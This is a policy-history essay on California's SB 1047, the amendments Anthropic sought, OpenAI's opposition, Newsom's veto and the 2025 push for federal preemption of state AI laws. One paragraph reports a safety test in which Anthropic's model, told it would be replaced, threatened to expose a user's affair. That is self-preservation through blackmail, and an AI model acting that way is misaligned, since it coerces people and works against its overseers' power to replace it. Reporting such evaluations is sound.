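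2. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
3. Once the model was in use, it had to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

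SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from an AI system that acted with little supervision and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. A final clause added other harms of comparable severity. Harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

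Press reports often called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch". It applied only to copies that a developer controlled, so developers did not have to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. They did have to take reasonable care that copies and modified versions would not pose unreasonable risks, which worried open-source developers more than the shutdown requirement did.

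The attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules, but could seek fines for breaking the safety rules only if the violation had hurt someone, led to property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Fines were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that had just reached the $100 million threshold, the caps were $10 million and $30 million, which are small compared with a $500 million catastrophe, though the attorney general could also seek damages. Courts could order developers to comply even if no harm had occurred.

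The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, open-source developers and experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. California's Government Operations Agency would adjust the computing thresholds, write binding rules for auditors and issue guidance on safety, all subject to the board's approval. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check certain customers' identities, and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. Nobody needed the state's permission to train or release a model, and the Assembly committee stressed that the bill was not a licensing regime.

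### What Anthropic asked for in July

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly's appropriations committee a "support if amended" letter. It did not support the bill as it stood but wanted to keep what it called the "safety core", the idea that every frontier developer should have a safety protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. Anthropic already had such a protocol, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar ones.

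Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders against a developer for inadequate precautions before any damage has occurred. In the version it was commenting on, a protocol had to include testing good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. Developers also had to consider guidance from a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, and the state could sue for large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

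Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic said that officials who had never built a frontier model might well choose the wrong standards, which developers would then have to follow.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each company would decide what went into its protocol, and the state would mostly make sure that companies published their protocols and were honest about them. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if a terrorist or some other user had done the damage. Anthropic contrasted this with the case of a laptop maker, whom no court would blame for an attack planned on one of its machines. Unlike a laptop maker, an AI developer can train its product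 to refuse to help with an attack.

That does extend responsibility, but damages can't undo mass casualties, and a company whose assets are smaller than the damage will never pay for all of it. Deterrence also works badly on people who think the danger is imaginary. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, since sceptics could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril", though the danger would mostly have been to other people.

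The letter also listed many smaller changes. The table below gives the main ones, whether each would have loosened or tightened the bill, and how each compares with the text the legislature passed.

| Change Anthropic sought | Effect on the bill | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Loosens | Partly: fines now needed harm or an imminent threat, but court orders did not |
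| Count the quality of a company's protocol when deciding liability for a catastrophe | Mostly tightens | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Loosens | Partly: the division went, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Let that agency raise the threshold for covered models | Loosens | Partly: it could move the computing threshold up or down |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing one with the division | Mixed | Yes, and the attorney general could see the full version |
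| Drop uniform public pricing for AI models and computing | Loosens | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large computing customers | Loosens | No |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and exclude contractors | Loosens | No |
| Expect less precision and reproducibility in testing | Loosens | Mostly no |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Loosens | Yes |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" and delete its catch-all clause | Loosens | Mostly no |
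| Make fine-tuned models count as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Loosens | Partly: $10 million, without the 10% test |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) with secure storage | Loosens | Partly: the bill no longer mentioned deletion |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Loosens | No |
| Fix wording that might have prevented outside testing | Neither | Apparently yes |

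Twelve of the fifteen changes would have loosened the bill. This count treats every change equally, though narrowing pre-harm enforcement matters far more than changing the reporting deadline. Weighting the changes by importance would not make the list look any stricter.

The one request that mostly tightened the bill also suited Anthropic. Under the final wording, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of similar developers. That would have raised the risk for a company with a weak protocol and lowered it for one with a good protocol, which Anthropic believed it had. The request to publish protocols was similar. It would have made publication a legal duty, but required little more of most leading developers, who had already promised to publish theirs.

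Some of the requests concerned ordinary business interests more than the science of safety. Anthropic said the whistleblower clause could lead employees to leak intellectual property, and that deleting a model would destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and resources to create. Both points are reasonable, but they would apply even if best practices were settled.

### What the amendments changed

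Legislators made their main changes to the bill in mid-August. By the table's count, they adopted five of Anthropic's requests, adopted five in part and mostly or wholly refused five. The most important change removed the state's power to fine a developer for weak precautions that had neither harmed nor threatened anyone. Legislators also changed the standard for protocols from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk, a familiar idea in negligence law.

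The final bill was more lenient on one point than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act against a developer just for failing to publish a protocol. Under the final text, the attorney general could get a court order against such a developer, but the clause on fines applied only if there was harm or an imminent threat.

The June version of the bill would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The final bill moved the start of audits forward to 2026, which Anthropic had not asked for, but dropped the certificate, so an auditor's criticism would not hold up a release.

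Anthropic clearly influenced the result, and so did others. Nidumolu wrote in the Reuters report *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* that Senator Scott Wiener had relied partly on the company's input. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener's office credited open-source advocates, Anthropic and others with helping to improve the bill. Wiener had also promised the Assembly committee in June, a month before Anthropic sent its letter, that he would keep working on enforcement and whistleblower protection, so he might have softened the enforcement rules without the letter.

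He got no guarantee of Anthropic's support in return. The company had promised to support the bill only if legislators made all the changes it requested. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the bill.

### Anthropic's August letter

On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill (Anthropic, 2024). He described it as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this.

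In the bill's favor, Amodei pointed out that some companies still had no safety protocol, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. He argued that the bill would fix this at very little cost. It would also give companies a reason to find out which precautions worked, because the answer would affect their liability. He thought companies like Anthropic could manage the burden, and the amendments had greatly reduced his worry that the bill would hurt innovation.

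Amodei mainly worried that the bill could indirectly bring back pre-harm enforcement. Auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its general duty of reasonable care, under binding rules from a state agency. If the agency wrote those rules badly, audits could become the rigid supervision that Anthropic had objected to in July. He also thought the attorney general could overreach by using the power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. He listed requests that legislators had turned down, including those on identity checks, reporting deadlines and whistleblowers. He believed the burdens would be manageable if officials showed restraint.

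Amodei's letter leaned in favour of the bill but did not endorse it or ask Newsom to sign it. He set out the pros and cons to inform the governor's decision, then gave advice on regulating AI that would apply whether or not the bill became law. He also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's backers, who he thought had realised too late how much unnecessary burdens could harm their cause.

He wrote that, in theory, the federal government might be best placed to handle catastrophic risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. He thought that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years.

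### OpenAI's letter and the replies to it

On the same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) agreed with the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but said that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. Kwon argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security and that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. If states built their own agencies, he said, they would compete for a small pool of specialists. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that SB 1047 in particular might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He accepted that states could handle subjects such as deepfakes, bias in hiring and the building of data centres.

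This was partly consistent with Altman's Senate testimony, in which he had also asked for federal rules. But Altman had wanted an agency that could refuse to license a dangerous model. The federal measures that Kwon praised were a presidential executive order, which included voluntary commitments by companies, and bills to back the new US AI Safety Institute, widen access to computing for research and fund AI education. As Kwon described them, none of the bills would have stopped the release of a dangerous model or penalised a developer for poor precautions. OpenAI did not ask Congress to pass SB 1047's requirements as a national law. In practice, OpenAI was asking for deregulation, because it wanted to block a state rule and named no federal rule of similar strength to replace it.

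Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right. Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and the Board of Frontier Models, but not to the tests, protocols or audits. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but said it had failed to. California had passed its own data privacy law for the same reason, and the exodus of companies that the industry had predicted did not happen. Wiener added that SB 1047 would apply to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office. A company could still have kept its newest models out of California, but it would have lost a very large market.

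Two former OpenAI employees were harsher. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. OpenAI had already promised the White House and a summit in Seoul that it would do most of what the bill required. The main difference, they wrote, was that the law would make companies prove they were doing so. They said Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

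They also pointed out that Congress could override the California law at any time by passing its own. Under its text, SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it. This largely answers OpenAI's argument for federal rules, because the bill would have applied only until Congress acted. It doesn't address Kwon's better point, the worry about scarce expertise.

Saunders and Kokotajlo had a grievance against OpenAI, their former employer. They accused it of making departing staff choose between signing away the right to criticise it and losing valuable shares. Their comparison with Anthropic is still useful, because they had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI's rival. They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but said that it had raised specific concerns, asked for specific amendments and then judged the result fairly.

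### The other opponents, and Musk

Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern. According to Nidumolu, Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to developing and deploying AI. Meta had more to lose than most from the duty of care over modified copies, because it published its Llama models for anyone to download and alter.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democrats in Congress from Silicon Valley districts, set out the open-source objection more fully in a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly after the August amendments. Both welcomed the new public reporting requirements and supported protection for whistleblowers, but they still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They argued that the science of testing AI was too immature to support a law like this, and that anyone trying to build a biological weapon could download a model released in another state.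 They preferred controls on the physical equipment such weapons need.

They also thought that the bill could protect the largest companies. Developers would have a reason to stop publishing their models, and small firms that built on those models would suffer. If only a few large companies had to comply, they might also gain influence over the officials enforcing the law. The first argument is plausible, but the second is harder to accept in this case because most of the largest companies were trying to stop the bill. The bill would also have spared most small firms. Only a company that spent more than $100 million on computing to train a model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one that was already covered, would have had to write a protocol and pay an auditor.

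Elon Musk, unlike the other heads of large developers, supported the bill. On 26 August he wrote on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. He had called for AI regulation for years, and his own company, xAI, was building a computing cluster big enough to train covered models. He was also suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed taking the opposite side. Still, the bill would have bound xAI in the same way as its rivals, so his support counts as asking for a rule that would constrain his own company. But he expressed that support in a single post, only two days before the Assembly voted.

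### The veto

The bill passed easily, and The Hill reported "weeks of skepticism" about what Newsom would do with it. He vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill also ignored how people used a system, so a large model doing something trivial would face strict standards while a small one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data would face none. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and he warned against curtailing innovation.

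Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He said California had a role in regulating the national security risks of AI, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's stated reasons were no closer to Anthropic's. Anthropic had wanted the state to be able to narrow the bill to fewer models, whereas Newsom complained that it covered too few kinds. None of the amendments the companies had discussed in public would have met that objection. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the alternative, restricting uses instead of development, was unworkable because nobody could enforce the restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves. His argument is too sweeping, since governments restrict the uses of many products, but it has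 some force for a model that anyone can copy.

A cost threshold also exempts almost everybody, a practical advantage that Newsom did not discuss. A rule that covered small, specialised models as well would have applied to start-ups and universities, which many of the bill's opponents said they were protecting.

After the veto, Wiener wrote that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported.

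### Whether Anthropic weakened the bill or tried to save it

The case against Anthropic is that it warned of catastrophe within a few years, then asked California not to punish inadequate precautions until a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It obtained large concessions without committing to anything, and when it finally spoke in the bill's favour, it did so hesitantly. If a developer known for its concern about safety called the original bill unworkable, less concerned companies could easily say the same about any version.

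Anthropic's defenders say that the original bill could never have become law, and that the company was trying to turn it into one that could. Amodei has made this argument himself. In December 2026 he replied on X to criticism of Anthropic's record on AI policy, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) published a full translation of his post in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？*.

He recalled that Anthropic quickly concluded that the large companies hated the bill far more than they hated most legislation, and that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them became neutral or supportive. He did not count Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, as large. For several weeks he spent hours a day rereading the bill, asking other companies what worried them, and studying sceptical writers and the history of regulation in other industries. He then drafted several alternative designs, discussed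 them with the bill's authors, and wrote most of the July letter.

By his account, Anthropic also tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition, and he believes it nearly succeeded. The other companies eventually decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to make further concessions because it would then no longer have thought the bill worth supporting. He called Newsom to repeat the views in the August letter. He also said that an investor had threatened Anthropic to try to make it oppose the bill outright, and that some AI safety advocates had attacked it from the other direction because they misread the politics.

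This is one participant's recollection, given more than two years later during an argument about his company's reputation. The documents from 2024 support parts of it. The July letter said openly that the amendments were meant to broaden support, which fits the strategy he described, and Wiener's office confirmed that Anthropic had worked on the bill. Amodei is the only source for the phone call, the threat and the negotiations with other companies. His description of the August letter as cautious support is fair if the emphasis is on "cautious".

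The claim that the original bill was doomed is harder to check. The state Senate had passed an earlier, stricter version by 32 votes to 1, and Michigan Public (2024) described the final votes as overwhelming. The obstacle was Governor Newsom, and several members of California's delegation to Congress had urged him to veto the bill if it reached him. He rejected even the softened version, so it is hard to imagine him signing the stricter one. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter transparency law, which also fits Amodei's view. But the veto of the amended bill is not evidence that one neutral company would have changed Newsom's mind, and nothing in his stated reasons suggests that it would.

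OpenAI's letter is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry nearly came to accept the bill. Kwon objected to any state regulation of frontier models, so no amendment to a state bill could have satisfied him. OpenAI may have been more flexible in private, or Amodei may have been thinking mainly of Google, Meta or Microsoft.

Anthropic weakened the bill and acknowledged this at the time, in milder terms. If the original bill had no chance of becoming law, the amendments did not deprive Californians of any protection they would otherwise have had, although they may have lowered the starting point for later bills. Some supporters did not think the amendments had gutted the bill. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz called the revised text "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get."

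The best evidence of Anthropic's intentions is that it told the governor the bill was probably worth having, even though legislators had not granted many of its requests. Their refusal gave it an easy excuse to oppose the bill or stay silent. Google, one of its main investors, had objected to the bill, and OpenAI was fighting it. Anthropic would not have told the governor this if it had only wanted to kill the bill, but it did not ask him to sign, as it would have done if it had been determined to see the bill become law.

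## The attempts to block state AI laws, 2025

After the veto of SB 1047, the largest AI companies took their objections to state regulation to the federal government. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, promising to remove barriers to AI, and his White House soon invited proposals for an "AI Action Plan". OpenAI and Google both asked in their proposals for relief from state AI laws. Ten weeks after OpenAI sent its proposals, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing nearly all of those laws.

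### What OpenAI offered in return for relief

OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 13 March and headed its first proposal "Preemption". State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI said such a patchwork could slow innovation and weaken America's lead. It also argued that the laws would help China, because states can enforce them much more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones.

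OpenAI proposed letting companies volunteer to work with a federal body under the Commerce Department, perhaps a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reported that the companies would share their models with the government. Officials would learn about the models' risks and abilities, set up testing on secure federal premises and coordinate technical standards for national security risks. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". OpenAI's example of such a regulation was SB 1047, which had been vetoed nearly six months earlier. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

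OpenAI's request was narrower than the figure of 781 bills suggests. It covered only laws on the security of frontier models, and only companies that joined the partnership. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 had made the same distinction, leaving deepfakes and hiring bias to the states. In 2023, however, Altman had wanted the government to license frontier models, whereas the proposed partnership was "purely voluntary and optional". OpenAI specified no test that a model would have to pass and no penalty for failing one. If leaving the partnership meant losing protection from state laws, the government would have gained some leverage over companies, but OpenAI did not say what a company would have to do to keep that protection. OpenAI was mainly asking for deregulation and offering the government information in return.

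Google also asked for federal policy that would "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget. Just Security lists preemption among the main themes of the submissions, which came from think tanks and trade groups as well as AI developers.

### Altman's second Senate testimony

On 8 May, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, wanted Congress to treat AI as lightly as it had treated the early internet. Altman said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). Two years earlier, he had proposed such a requirement, enforced by an agency that could revoke a developer's licence.

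Altman was lukewarm even about voluntary standards. When senators asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He did say he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing* reported that he also said it was hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with fifty different sets of state rules.

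The first hearing was about how to oversee AI and the second about how to beat China, and witnesses mostly answer the questions that senators ask. That explains a change of emphasis, but it doesn't fully explain why Altman used the word "disastrous" for a policy he had recommended himself. The main guess in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, is that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood of the time. He might also have come to think that the drawbacks of licensing outweighed its benefits. If so, the senators would have benefited from hearing why, since he had told their colleagues that the most powerful models could go badly wrong.

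Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified beside him. Lima-Strong describes all four witnesses as urging a hands-off approach, though Smith mostly emphasized getting other countries to adopt American technology.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House put the moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending measures that was Trump's main legislative goal, and passed it by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May (IAPP, *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). The moratorium was in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI (U.S. Congress, bill text). It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate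 commerce".

The third category, automated decision systems, was very broad. It covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issued a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. Much ordinary credit-scoring software would fit this definition.

States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to help people adopt AI, for instance by speeding up permits. Laws that treated AI the same as other technology were supposed to survive too, but the drafting made this uncertain because the House joined the two conditions with "and". On a literal reading, a law had to meet both, and few consumer protection laws would. States could also enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty, an exception the House added shortly before the vote.

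Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, gave the exceptions a more generous reading and still found a wide effect. His employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for safeguards on AI, but he granted that preemption could in principle spare small firms a lot of expense. He then went through a sample of state laws one by one:

- An Illinois law against discrimination by AI in hiring would probably become unenforceable, and so would a Utah law that makes companies tell consumers in some circumstances that they are dealing with AI.
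- A Texas privacy law that lets people opt out of automated profiling might go, although it isn't mainly about AI.
- California's rules on how its own agencies use AI would probably survive, since they don't regulate interstate commerce.

Haykel also expected the moratorium to block frontier safety laws like SB 1047 and New York's proposed RAISE Act. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

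The provision went far beyond what OpenAI and Google had asked for in March. It covered every use of AI as well as frontier development, and it required nothing from companies in return. Still, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* names OpenAI and Google among the firms that pushed for it. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass it. Neither report reproduces a letter or proposed wording, so they don't show which version of the text each company would have preferred.

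Senate Republicans had to redesign the measure to fit a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, a bill passed this way can't contain provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. On 5 June the Commerce Committee therefore changed the ban to a funding condition, under which states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get additional money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. Haykel noted that this version also dropped the exception for criminal penalties. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, let the condition stay in the bill, which Bloomberg Law's *Senate Keeps Ban on State AI Rules in Trump Tax Bill* (2025) called a win for tech companies.

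Opposition came from both parties. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists legislators from all fifty states, forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws that protect children online. She reached a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, but the deal collapsed during overnight voting. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

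The Senate was less hostile to preemption than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision he had negotiated, because by then it had no chance of passing. Still, the companies couldn't keep even a weakened version in the bill once Republican governors and child safety advocates had turned against it.

### Amodei's case against the freeze

Anthropic was the only leading developer to oppose the moratorium publicly. Amodei did so in a New York Times guest essay on 5 June, the day the Senate committee released its version. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes the essay at length. He called the motives understandable, since inconsistent state laws could be burdensome or weaken America against China, but thought a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument".

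His first premise was that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that nobody could say what it would be doing in ten. He described a test in which Anthropic's newest model, told that it was about to be replaced, threatened to reveal a user's affair to his wife. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* adds that he also cited worrying results from OpenAI's and Google's models, and compared such experiments to wind-tunnel trials for aircraft.

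Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told *Reason* that the blackmail test was "very contrived" (*This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*). It was, but contrived tests can still be informative, and Amodei's premise doesn't depend on this one. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, uses history to defend much the same point. The first homes got electric power in the 1880s, and it took decades of court cases, state commissions and federal laws to settle which government should regulate what. Nobody could have divided those responsibilities sensibly within a few years of the invention, and Bullock thinks the same is true of AI. But rapid change is also a reason not to write detailed state laws now, which weakens Amodei's case. Bullock admits that early regulation can lock in mistakes, and Amodei partly addressed the problem by asking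 states to keep their laws narrow.

The second premise was that no federal rule would fill the gap. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the moratorium would give the country "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". The first half of that was a little too strong, because states would have kept some generally applicable laws, but the second half was right. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that Congress has usually replaced the state laws it overrides with a federal rule. Airline deregulation in 1978 is the best-known exception, and Bullock points out that it displaced only state rules on fares, routes and services. States continued to regulate airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage.

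Amodei therefore concluded that Congress and the White House should set a national transparency standard instead of a moratorium. Developers of the most capable models would have to adopt policies for testing them, and publish those policies along with the steps they planned to take against serious risks. They would also have to disclose what they had done, in light of the test results, to make a model safe before releasing it. Amodei saw the standard partly as a way for Congress to learn enough to decide whether stronger rules were necessary. He did not propose audits, licences or any power to stop a release.

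He objected to blocking state laws without a federal standard to replace them, but he accepted the idea of a federal standard that would override state transparency rules. He wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome", and that if Congress adopted a federal standard, it "could" then supersede them. He did not say whether that standard should also override state laws on liability, audits or discrimination.

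All this was consistent with the position Anthropic had taken on SB 1047 the year before.

### The critics' answer

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of new technology, thought Amodei had misdescribed the choice. He wrote on X that the leading state proposals contained audit requirements, assessments of algorithms, consumer disclosures and in some cases criminal penalties. He argued that opposing the moratorium left all of these possible, whatever Amodei said about narrow transparency laws. Chilson called the alternative a "transparency-only federal floor", but a floor would have let states keep their audits and penalties, so his argument works only if the federal standard is a ceiling that states cannot exceed.

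He was right about some of the proposals. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a Colorado law, then due to take effect in June 2026, that would require developers of systems used for important decisions about jobs, housing or health care to document those systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. New York's frontier bill would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of deadly or very costly incidents. Bills in California and Nebraska would have required outside audits of some systems.

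These examples were not typical. The same paper cites a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, which found that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Twenty-two of those states acted against AI-made sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen acted against undisclosed or improper use of AI in political advertising. Only Colorado had passed a broad law with significant duties for developers. Bills about the most advanced models were pending in three states and consisted largely of transparency rules and whistleblower protections. Chilson had a good argument for overriding a few particular laws, but not for a ten-year freeze on all of them.

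Mittelsteadt objected even to narrow state laws. He said that fifty separate transparency regimes would be a burden, and might make models harder to understand if each state required different information. But he thought a national transparency rule was "absolutely the way to go", so his goal was close to Amodei's. They differed on whether states should be allowed to act while Congress was deciding.

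Reason itself made the harsher charge that Amodei wanted regulation to shut out Anthropic's competitors. The essay offers little support for this. Publishing a testing policy is cheap for anyone who can afford to train a frontier model, and the proposed standard would not have kept any company out of the market. A fairer criticism is that the standard would have cost Anthropic almost nothing, since, as Amodei noted, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies voluntarily.

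According to the Washington Examiner, Anthropic increased its lobbying budget every quarter from the end of 2023 until the autumn of 2025 and hired people with ties to both parties. Its lobbyists very likely talked to senators about the moratorium in June 2025, but the spending totals don't show whether they were as relaxed about eventual preemption as Amodei was in his essay.

### Sacks's accusation

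The campaign continued after the Senate vote. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, endorsed a more limited form of preemption. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed much of the plan, including its support for safety testing, and repeated its request for a transparency standard. The company also endorsed SB 53, a new California bill on frontier AI.

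In October, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X on 14 October, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company gets the rules, or the officials who enforce them, to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks added that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

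Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic had disagreed with "a single proposed amendment" in the budget bill, which 99 senators later voted to remove from the bill. He said Anthropic had always preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws but could not wait for Congress. SB 53 exempted companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

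Most start-ups that buy access to Anthropic's models would indeed have been exempt. The reply was weaker on the few start-ups with enough money to train a rival model, which Anthropic might have most reason to fear. One of those could outgrow the exemption and still be far smaller than Anthropic, whose revenue was by then running at $7 billion a year. But such a company would have had to publish its safety protocols, a requirement that would do little to stop it from competing with Anthropic.

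Sacks's claim about the "frenzy" doesn't fit the record. Most state laws passed in 2024 concerned deepfakes, election advertising and other subjects on which there is no sign that Anthropic took the lead. Anthropic had also asked legislators to loosen the most important frontier bill of that year. His claim fits SB 53 better, since Anthropic wanted that bill to pass. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether both sides were being hypocritical, since Sacks and several colleagues came from Silicon Valley businesses with money at stake, and Anthropic was raising billions to build the technology it was warning about.

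Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is better evidence of its motives than its warnings are, because the moratorium would have shielded the company from state regulation for years. By opposing it, Anthropic risked being regulated by any of the fifty states, including through the kinds of audits and release bans it had resisted in California. It also annoyed the Trump administration, which was one of its customers. Axios judged that Anthropic's efforts on regulation would not help it gain influence in Trump's Washington, though they might help it recruit researchers who cared about safety.

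Self-interest could still have played a part. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress is most likely to pass a national rule when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal one. A company that wanted a light federal standard, close to its existing practice, therefore had a reason to preserve the threat of state laws. Someone who simply thought that AI was dangerous would have had the same reason. Unlike Anthropic's voluntary policy, the standard would also have prevented the company from stopping publication when it became embarrassing. That is a modest constraint, and it would have been a greater burden on any rival that disclosed less.

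Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, after leaving the White House (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

### The defence bill and the executive order

On 20 November 2025 congressional Republicans tried to add preemption to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has to pass every year. They did not publish the wording. Bullock wrote a few days later that he doubted they would succeed. To pass preemption as an ordinary bill, they would have needed votes from about seven Democratic senators, and he thought those senators would want real federal rules in exchange. This attempt failed too, after objections from Republican governors including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas.

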